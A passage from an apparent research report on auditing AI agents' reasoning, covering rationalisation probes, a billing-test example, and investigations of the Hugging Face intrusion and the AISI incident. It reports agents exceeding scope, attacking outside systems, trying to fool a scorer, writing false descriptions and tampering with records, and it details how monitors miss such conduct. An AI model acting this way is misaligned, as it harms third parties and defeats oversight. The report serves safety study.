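| Hard multiple-choice questions, with a pattern in the example answers | 5% (75% for Grok 3 Mini, which this average excludes) |
| Writing code with a free choice of library | 93% |

The coding result is encouraging for the billing run, but those models wrote a single program in one reply rather than working as agents. The monitor also had access only to summaries of the Claude models' reasoning.

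When the model had to connect several scattered facts before the detail could affect its choice, detection on a subset of the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%, because the model had to do much of that reasoning in the text. When the system prompt told models to concentrate on practical factors, detection on everyday choices fell to 5%, but the detail changed nearly as many decisions as before. An operator who adds such an instruction to reduce bias may therefore mostly remove the evidence of bias from the record.

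### Probes compared with reading the text

If the text leaves the influence out, the hidden states may still contain a sign of it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested this with hints on three small models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. The questions came from four multiple-choice sets covering general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. Each hint presented an option as an expert's view, as the model's own earlier answer or as the correct choice in the question's metadata. The researchers sorted the runs by comparing the answers with and without the hint. For a hint towards B, the categories are:

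| Category | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A | B |
| Aligned | B | B |
| Resistant | A | A |

Motivated and aligned runs both end in B, so they can't be told apart by the answer alone. Among runs with expert or metadata hints, the researchers excluded those whose reasoning contained words such as "hint" or "expert", so that the text would contain few clues. Presenting the hint as the model's own earlier answer produced the most motivated runs. Algebra questions produced the most resistant runs, presumably because a model that can calculate the answer needs a hint less.

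Non-linear probes were trained on the hidden states just before the reasoning began and just after it ended. For comparison, GPT-5-nano read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and estimated whether the hint was responsible for the answer.

Before any reasoning, the probes separated motivated from aligned runs about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the whole text. On the harder test of separating motivated runs from all others, including resistant ones, before the model had answered, their AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. After the reasoning, the probes did much better than GPT-5-nano on Qwen and Gemma, and better by a smaller margin on Llama.

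The Llama result may have arisen because less information about the hint was available to any probe in Llama's hidden state at the end of the reasoning. The researchers also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named, using the hidden state at that point. These were more than 86% accurate for Qwen and Gemma in every setting. For Llama they were less accurate, though still well above chance. Llama may process hints differently, and an auditor cannot assume that a detector design that works on one family of models will work equally well on another.

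The result also depends on where in the reasoning the probe is applied. In one test on Qwen, a probe on the twentieth layer identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell to near chance in the middle and recovered to 95% by the end. Logging software that sampled only the middle would have missed the hint almost entirely.

These results are good evidence that hidden states contain a usable signal, but the comparison gives the probes an advantage, because they learned from thousands of labelled examples while GPT-5-nano is a small model working from instructions. The labels are also unreliable, because each depends on one run with the hint and one without. If a model is almost equally likely to choose A or B, a trivial change of wording could flip its answer, and the run would count as motivated.

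In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared probes with a stronger monitor, GPT-5.2, on nine tasks, including predicting when a model would stop reasoning, estimating how undecided it was, and spotting unusual answers. On six of the nine, the best trained classifier beat the best monitor. Some of these classifiers used only word frequencies in the text, so part of their advantage came from training on examples rather than from access to hidden states.

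Two of the tasks concern rationalisation, and the researchers labelled them using 50 runs with the influence and 50 without. In the first, a user gives an opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, and the classifier must tell whether the model agreed because of it. On an adjusted form of g-mean², where chance is 0.25, a linear probe scored 0.81, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.83 when given a few examples. When the question changed to whether an online comment was sarcastic, both fell to about chance.

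In the second task, the user mentions a Stanford professor's answer. On familiar questions, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 and the best probe 0.66. On questions about everyday physical tasks, an attention probe scored 0.67 and GPT-5.2, given no examples, scored 0.46. Neither method was reliably better, and a detector's score on one kind of task was a poor guide to its score on another.

Ivanova and colleagues also found two shortcuts that could inflate results elsewhere. When the professor's answer could be wrong, monitors reached an AUROC above 0.96, largely because they could solve the question themselves and see that the model's answer was wrong. The researchers therefore made the professor always right. In the task with the user's opinion, a simple measure of the model's indecision reached an AUROC of 0.83 without any information about the influence. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes may have relied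 partly on indecision too, since a model with a weak preference is easier to sway.

### Justifications that come from training

The most likely influence in the billing run is the agent's training, not its prompt. Developers train coding agents by reinforcement learning, which generates many attempts at a task and strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Passing tests is an obvious thing to score. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) studied what happens to reasoning when such training conflicts with later instructions.

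Researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings. They rewarded it in one for complying with harmful requests, and in the other four for recommending the risky option, the safe option, the immediate reward or the delayed reward. They then tested each model with a list of principles in the system prompt that called for the opposite. As training went on, the models followed the principles less and produced more strained arguments that they were following them. One such argument was that writing a racist essay would help society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism.

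These arguments misled a small monitor, an untrained copy of the same Llama model. The researchers showed it the principles and the final answer, first without the reasoning and then with it. In a growing number of cases, it correctly reported a violation without the reasoning but approved the answer with it. A larger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled in at most two of about 60 cases. An auditor can run a similar check with little effort by having a monitor judge the billing edit with and without the remark about renewal dates, and looking closely at any case where the reasoning changes the verdict.

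In the main version of the experiment, the researchers used the system prompt to ask the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles, which encourages it to justify that answer after the fact. With a plainer instruction, the trend usually remained but was less smooth. The researchers also ran each experiment only once, on one small model that answered single questions and did not act as an agent.

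Howe and Carroll use "motivated reasoning" for any reasoning that works towards a desired outcome, and they separate it from faithfulness. A model's text could accurately record a biased process, or it could be a careful argument unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Under the three conditions, text is a rationalisation only if it leaves out or denies the bias, so a record that isn't a rationalisation can still contain bad reasoning.

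An influence from training is also harder to remove than a hint, because the auditor can't delete it from the prompt. An auditor with access to an earlier version of the model could run that version on the same input. Otherwise, the auditor has to change the situation so that the trained preference no longer favours the answer.

### A tag for the billing run

A tag should contain enough for someone else to check it. This one, with invented values, marks the remark about renewal dates in the sample record:

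| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run and step | billing-0417, event 5 |
| Verdict | Possible rationalisation, unconfirmed |
| Suspected influence | Editing the test was the quickest way to a pass |
| Score | 0.91 (the detector tags anything above 0.80) |
| Detector | Shortcut probe 2.3, layer 24, with a hash of its weights |
| Known error rates | Catches 90% and wrongly tags 5%, on coding runs it was not trained on |
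| Evidence | The text never mentions the easy pass, and the agent never looked up the company's renewal rule |
| Confirming replay | From event 4, with the influence removed, and separately with the stated reason contradicted |

The suspected influence has to be specific enough for a replay to test. The detector's version matters because a new version may score the same step differently. The error rates should come from runs like the one under audit, because detectors did badly on unfamiliar questions in Ivanova and colleagues' tests.

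For the replay, the auditor could continue the run from the test result 100 times under each of three conditions. The counts are again invented.

| Change to the input | Runs that edit the test |
|---|---|
| None | 46 of 100 |
| The developer adds that the task may end with the test still failing | 12 of 100 |
| The developer adds that billing periods include the last day | 41 of 100 |

Removing the need for a pass cut the edits from 46 to 12. By the formula for hints, at least (0.46 − 0.12) / 0.46, or 74%, of the edits depended on that need. Contradicting the renewal rule cut the edits only from 46 to 41, which could easily be chance. These results would make a strong case for rationalisation, given that the text doesn't mention the easy pass. If contradicting the rule had instead cut the edits to 3, the agent would have been responding to the facts about billing periods, and the auditor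 should withdraw the tag.

Contradicting the rule in the developer's message is better than rewriting the agent's own remark, since models often disregard sentences they did not produce. But any added line may have unintended effects. Permission to leave the test failing, for example, might suggest to the agent that the test is right, so the auditor should try several wordings. The replays also show only what the agent tends to do. Up to 26% of the edits might have happened without the influence, and the edit in the original run could be one of them.

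Little of the research behind such a tag comes from agents. Young, Mirtaheri and Belkin used multiple-choice questions, and both rationalisation tasks from Ivanova and colleagues offer a fixed set of answers. The evidence from agents is the log-file experiment, the climate-change case and the grading experiment. These changed the agents' reasoning or input, and none of them tested a probe. An operator would have to train and test a detector on its own agents' runs, using replays to produce the labels.

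### How often a tag would be right

Even a good detector produces mostly false tags if rationalisation is rare. Suppose an agent's run has 200 decision points and 2 of them (1%) involve a rationalisation. If the detector catches 90% of rationalisations and wrongly tags 5% of the other decision points, it will produce on average about 2 correct tags and 10 false ones.

| | Decision points | Tagged |
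|---|---|---|
| Rationalised | 2 | 1.8 |
| Not rationalised | 198 | 9.9 |
| Total | 200 | 11.7 |

On average, 1.8 of the 11.7 tags are right, or about 15%, so an auditor who treated each tag as a finding would usually be wrong.

These error rates are also optimistic, because a detector that catches 90% of rationalisations and clears 95% of other reasoning has a g-mean² of 0.855, slightly above the best score in Ivanova and colleagues' test with the user's opinion. If the detector cleared only 90%, it would produce 19.8 false tags, and about 8% of its tags would be right.

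Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few cases. If the detector caught every rationalisation but still wrongly tagged 5% of the other cases, 17% of its tags would be right. If it still caught 90% but wrongly tagged only 0.5%, 65% would be right. Tags are also more likely to be right when the auditor has a reason to look at a particular step. Perhaps 20% of edits that later turned out to be harmful involve a rationalisation, and among those edits about 82% of the original detector's tags would be right. A tag on the billing edit, which an auditor examines because customers paid the wrong amount, therefore deserves more weight than the same tag in a routine scan.

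A tag justifies a closer look, in which the auditor can read the surrounding steps, compare them with the commands that ran, and run the replays. It is not enough to conclude that the agent meant to deceive anyone. Training that rewards passing tests can produce a convenient argument without any plan to mislead, and a probe trained to separate motivated from aligned runs has not been trained to detect such a plan. A tag also doesn't establish that the action was wrong. The same edit would have been correct at a company whose billing periods do end the day before renewal, even if the agent had made it only to get the test to pass.

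## What investigators learned from the reasoning records of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had stored the agents' chains of thought, and it later let outside researchers read them. Before it did, AI executives publicly demanded details and asked, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), "How did it rationalize its behavior?" Investigators had to answer that question for hundreds of agents, not for one agent's doubtful remark as in the billing example.

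### The incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

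They held these discussions on a shared server, where agents stuck on their tasks had found a way to leave notes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this unsanctioned message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

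### The records the investigators received

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, with raw chains of thought.

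The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. The investigators estimated when each action happened by interpolating between moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example in the output of a command. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Estimates like these are good enough to chart the attack hour by hour, but not always to determine which of two agents acted first.

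Most transcripts also had small gaps, partly because the agents' virtual machines sometimes reset to an earlier state. To measure what was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched for the action that produced each one. They found the action for 93 messages, only the likely author for six, and neither for one. They concluded that the transcripts covered nearly all the agents that mattered and a bit over 90% of what those agents did on the board.

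The first batches were much less complete. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators could trace only 3 of 15 sampled messages about the attack to an agent in that set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. The investigators received the fuller set on the third visit, and only then learned that over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, although all the cases they found were small, obvious tests. An auditor who accepts a company's selection of transcripts may therefore miss important conduct even if the company made the selection in good faith.

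### What the reasoning text added

The reasoning text suggests that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Their actions alone look like an attempt to steal answers, and OpenAI's technical report largely describes the break-in that way.

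The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Without the chains of thought, an investigator would have struggled to explain why agents that had the answers still broke into another company.

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts label the stated motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

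| Stated motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scorer for about 60 of them and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's transcript to learn about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that many agents were still attacking days after they had the correct flag, because of their beliefs about the scorer.

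The investigators also checked whether the agents had mistaken Hugging Face for a permitted target, since their assigned task was to break into software. In the transcripts they checked, they found no agent that had concluded Hugging Face was permitted. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

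That last remark is a poor justification, but it probably doesn't meet all three conditions for a rationalisation, because the agent states the influences openly. OpenAI quotes a similar passage from training. An agent that was supposed to recreate a program had copied the original. It asked itself whether this might be a "grading integrity issue", then dropped the question without answering it, writing, "We just need solve. Fine."

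Reasoning text can also show what an agent considered but decided not to do, which a list of actions would omit. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and a fourth vetoed the idea as social engineering. Such restraint was rare. The investigators also searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that thought of alerting a human. None did so, and one dismissed the idea because reporting the problem was not its task.

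The chains of thought were less informative about deception. The agents wrote freely about getting past automatic security checks but hardly ever about hiding from people. Yet some of them used bland, false descriptions, such as "Temporary CI network diagnostics", for malicious changes to Hugging Face's code. These descriptions are better evidence of concealment than anything in the reasoning, and an auditor who looked for plans to deceive people only in the chains of thought could have missed them.

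The agents do not seem to have doctored their reasoning text, even though they were very interested in altering the record of their actions. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues are unsure why the agents thought this. They suggest it may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought, so the models have had little reason to expect a scorer to read them. An agent that expected its reasoning to be read might write less openly, and the same kind of investigation would find less.

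### Errors by the AI analysts

Three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators estimate that this used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That is about $300 per transcript, including the analysis of the message board.

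The AI analysts made errors that took the investigators some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the falsified tool calls, and a later search designed to find them missed some. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which at least four were wrong.

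The results also depended on how the investigators worded their criteria, just as Young's results differed between two ways of judging hints. Under a strict definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates using looser criteria were around 50%.

More worryingly, the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the false description attached to it, without making clear that the conduct was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had obtained approval from the board. But the board consisted of other agents taking part in the same attack.

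This kind of error consistently makes the findings too charitable, so reading more transcripts in the same way would not average it out. The analysts also ran on one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any analyst lying to them, but they could not rule it out. A second reading by another developer's model would be a useful check, since that model is less likely to make the same mistakes.

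Anthropic has used its own model, Claude, in the same way on a much larger scale. In four incidents, Claude reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests after being told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. To look for other incidents, Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet use, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that contained them. Claude found the four known incidents and no others as serious. This is a weak test of the search, because a search that missed one in five incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time.

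### The terms of access

OpenAI set the period for the outside investigation as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or how well OpenAI had handled the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report before publication. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

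OpenAI limited the investigators to 30 raw quotations from the chains of thought in their published report, citing intellectual property. Their private report to the company had more than 100. They paraphrased the rest in the published version and marked where they were unsure what the agent had meant.

Paraphrasing an agent's reasoning can change its meaning. The outside report seems to paraphrase a passage that OpenAI's post quotes, in which an agent considers whether to look into some bugs to help another agent. The original reads, "Yet collective may yield generic route if someone frees time." In the paraphrase, the agent's help "might free other agents' time". The original is unclear about who would free whose time, or how. The paraphrase reflects only one possible reading and makes the agent sound more considerate and articulate than its own words do.

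In late July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, urged OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. But the outside review covered only a narrow period, and OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The prompt would help people outside the company check the investigators' reading of the transcripts. The investigators write that the instructions clearly allowed only the specified weakness, but readers cannot compare that summary with the prompt's wording.

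METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from giving outsiders access. They say this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and negotiating the text, though they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, and they praise OpenAI for sharing unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way. The access was unusually good, but readers still have to rely on three people's judgement for almost everything in the transcripts.

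### Tracing the behaviour back to training

OpenAI investigated where the behaviour came from, one of the questions it had left out of the outside investigation. It searched the chains of thought, actions and final outputs from millions of past training and evaluation runs. Cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the research model, as had attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems for access that the task did not provide. In the training run that OpenAI measured, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply.

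In some of these cases the agent received a reward for the result, which reinforced the behaviour. For example, one agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp but had no proper way to set the time. It gained control of the machine, changed the time and earned the reward.

The July transcripts could not show whether an agent joined because its peers were already attacking, as it said, or whether that remark was an excuse for a habit that training had rewarded. The rise during training makes the habit a plausible part of the explanation. It does not prove that the habit caused any particular agent to join, because OpenAI did not train a comparison model without those rewards.

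The measured rates depend on OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor. OpenAI says it used hindsight to improve the monitor's ability to find these types of behaviour. That is a sensible way to measure how common a known behaviour was, but it makes the monitor look better than one built before anyone knew what to look for.

### An alarm a day earlier

OpenAI says in its technical report that if the monitoring system it now uses had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

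The timing is plausible. Agents restarted their message board on the afternoon of 8 July, and the first confirmed leak of data from a Hugging Face server came about 60 hours later. In between they wrote a great deal, quite openly, about cheating. The monitor would not have had to be very sensitive, either. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours of the main board's first message. If the monitor had only a 5% chance of catching each of them, and the chances were independent, it would have caught at least one of 50 with a probability of

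1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The chances would not be independent, because agents running on the same model tend to write in similar ways, so a monitor that misses one may miss them all.

OpenAI improved its monitor using this incident, so the incident is not a fair test of the monitor. The report also gives no false-alarm rate. That rate matters because the agents' assigned task was to break into software, so innocent runs would also contain plenty of suspicious text. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000 and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would have received 30 false alarms along with the real one.

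A page also achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. OpenAI's two accounts describe earlier occasions when people at the company had noticed part of the problem:

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July response were not aware of the board or its significance |
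| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of the shared server | Staff rebuilt the server, and testing resumed on 7 July |

The 27 June alert is the most important because responders correctly identified its cause and the run still continued. Responders might have reacted the same way to an earlier page in July. A chain-of-thought monitor could have made the agents' intentions clearer to them, but OpenAI's counterfactual covers only when the page would have gone out, not what people would have done next.

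OpenAI's new rules address this second part. Before the incident, it mainly monitored the chains of thought of coding agents that its staff used internally. It has since extended monitoring to training and evaluation runs for its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour who can end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

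The pause rule is the most important change because staff no longer decide whether a real problem is serious enough to justify stopping. It would have required the responders of 27 June to pause the run. But if false alarms are common, the rule will cause many needless pauses, and staff under pressure may start to dismiss alerts too readily. The rules will also be less effective if agents weaken the monitor, as some of OpenAI's have done.

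### Replaying the UK AI Security Institute's incident

Wijk and colleagues could read what the agents wrote but could not rerun the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either, so nobody could change one fact in a transcript and see whether an agent still joined the attack.

OpenAI came closest to such a test with a new evaluation that measures how often a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when OpenAI used the harness and system prompt of its commercial coding agent. The test changed the harness and the instructions together, so it doesn't show which mattered.

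Another incident in the same month allowed a closer look. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents internet access for a cybersecurity challenge. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The institute had run the challenge 122 times on several models. According to its figures in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations across 10 of those runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them.

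The institute then replayed the scenario with some facts changed and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

The replays are stronger evidence than a quotation because they compare the same scenario with and without a relevant fact. A sentence such as "The user only authorizes target server" shows that an agent had noted a fact, but not whether the fact affected its behaviour. The replay results count against the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it took the maintainer for part of the exercise, unless the model did not believe what it was told. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting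 incident* (October 2026).

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved, or they may behave well because they suspect a test. Comparing attack rates cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers might be able to tell by removing the directions in the models' hidden states for recognising an artificial scenario, as Anthropic did in its blackmail test, and counting the attacks again.

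### What hidden states could have added

The METR and Redwood report and OpenAI's technical report base all their findings about the Hugging Face agents on text and actions. Neither report describes any measurement of hidden states.

The written reasoning was enough for the main findings. The agents wrote down their false belief about the scorer and their awareness that the attack was out of scope, and their actions matched what they wrote. Hidden states would have been more useful for working out whether the agents' deliberation affected what they did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. An auditor could therefore have predicted, without reading its reasoning, that one of these agents would join, and a passage in which an agent wonders whether the attack is ethical is weak evidence that its choice was still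 undecided.

In one case described in OpenAI's post, an agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems when it wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. An auditor would want to measure the probability that the first agent would go ahead, both just before and just after that message. If it jumped from 0.3 to 0.9, the message probably changed the decision. If it was already 0.9 during the pause, the agent's objection had little effect on its decision even when it wrote it.

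OpenAI could still make this measurement because it has the model's weights in restricted storage. It could recompute the hidden states or continue the run from either point. Gaps in the transcripts would interfere only where they fall within the agent's context at the time.

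## Computation that does not appear in the text

Outsiders could explain the Hugging Face intrusion because the agents wrote down their beliefs and goals. An agent that did more of its reasoning inside its neural network, without writing it out, would leave a less complete record, even if the operator saved all of its text. How much a model can work out without writing depends on its design and ability, both of which changed in 2026.

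### The argument from necessity

Korbak and colleagues argue that a model has to write down some of its reasoning on hard tasks. The argument has four parts:

1. One pass through the network allows only a limited number of steps that depend on one another.
2. A task that needs more such steps forces the model to write intermediate results and read them back.
3. People can normally understand what the model writes, because it learned to write from human text.
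4. The most harmful actions need long planning, so some of the planning will be in the text.

The limit applies to the number of sequential steps, not the total amount of work. A network can add up 1,000 numbers in ten rounds by adding 500 pairs at once, then 250 pairs of results, and so on. But there seems to be no such shortcut for applying a scrambling function 1,000 times, each time to the previous result, so the network needs about 1,000 rounds. Only tasks like the scrambling one should force a model to write out intermediate results.

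Even a hard task forces an agent to write out only some of its reasoning. Suppose an agent rewriting a billing system needs to write out forty changes that depend on one another. Deciding to alter one inconvenient test takes only a step or two, so that decision could be missing from a chain of thought that is otherwise complete and accurate.

Training can make a model's written reasoning harder to follow. Korbak and colleagues point out that rewarding a model only for right answers does nothing to keep its reasoning legible, and that some earlier models trained this way drifted away from ordinary English. Penalizing long reasoning can also remove steps a reader would need.

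Korbak and colleagues treat the fourth part as an open question. They think sabotage, for example, probably requires planning and avoiding detection. But people are giving agents more high-stakes work, where one bad command can do a lot of damage. The billing edit made every customer's bill wrong and needed almost no planning.

### Opaque serial depth

Applying the argument to a particular model requires knowing how many steps fit between one readable output and the next. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) call this number opaque serial depth in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the network into simple operations that each combine two numbers or apply a function to one number. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step, so adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

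Their small example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The output is calculated the same way, except that it keeps negative totals.

| Stage | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
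| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

Suppose a network performs 9 steps of computation per run and runs 100 times, with each output becoming the next input. The longest stretch of unreadable computation is 9 steps if the outputs are readable words, but 900 if they are raw numbers that nobody can interpret.

The formal definition takes the most efficient way of arranging the operations:

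Depth(f) = minimum, over all circuits that compute f, of the longest path through the circuit.

A circuit here is a wiring diagram of simple operations. The opaque serial depth of a system is the largest circuit depth needed to compute any readable output from the readable outputs before it. The definition limits the size of the circuit because otherwise a huge table listing the right output for every input would make any computation look shallow.

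Nobody can search all possible circuits, so researchers calculate the depth of one known circuit, which gives an upper limit on the minimum depth. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the limit is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length, the limit is 11,662, and doubling the length would add 20. An upper limit suits the argument from necessity, but an auditor cannot tell from it how much of the available depth the model uses.

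The result depends heavily on which outputs count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to judgement. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule. An output counts as readable if it consists of tokens whose meanings came from training on human material and the developers have not altered the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data. Developers can apply this rule before training begins. But the measure ignores ordinary later training, even if that training makes the text illegible. A low figure therefore guarantees that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but a person may still be unable to follow them.

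For a standard transformer with L layers, hidden states of d numbers and T tokens, Redwood Research gives the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Applied to Llama 70B's dimensions with 131,072 tokens, this gives 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Changes to the design could increase it enormously:

| Design | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, reasoning in text | 6,880 |
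| Every layer runs three times for each token | 20,640 |
| 10,000 reasoning steps passed on as hidden states instead of words | 68,800,000 |

According to Redwood, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly for years. Developers have made models reason for longer mainly by letting them write more, which makes the reasoning easier to audit.

### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

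Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, in which a hidden state passes through the same layers several times before the model produces the next token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that this lets results from late layers return to earlier ones without passing through a written token, which an ordinary transformer does not allow. But the looping stops when the token appears, and nothing passes to the next token beyond what an ordinary transformer would pass. The number of loops therefore limits the extra depth, which does not build up over a long run.

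Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra is far from the last row of the table. The post also argues that a 32-layer model looped twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood replied that the number of loops might be low for now but easy to increase. One published model, Huginn, was trained with an average of 32 loops and can run with 64. Later published models use fewer: Ouro uses four, and Loopie, the largest so far, uses two. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether many loops are practical at Astra's scale. The experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former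 OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not, and called for an industry standard.

Researchers have not agreed on a limit for such a standard. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, once suggested that a model still relies mainly on text if every path of more than 100,000 operations passes through text. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks a loose limit means little, because specialists in circuit complexity have told him that a depth limit is useful only if it is very low. A standard would also have to specify how to count operations. Roger estimates that one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, but Redwood's formula gives about 8,000.

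### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reran its December 2025 evaluations, in which a monitor model answers questions about what another model did. The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it had access only to the chain of thought. It did better on Astra when it had access only to actions and final outputs, and generally worse when it had access to everything.

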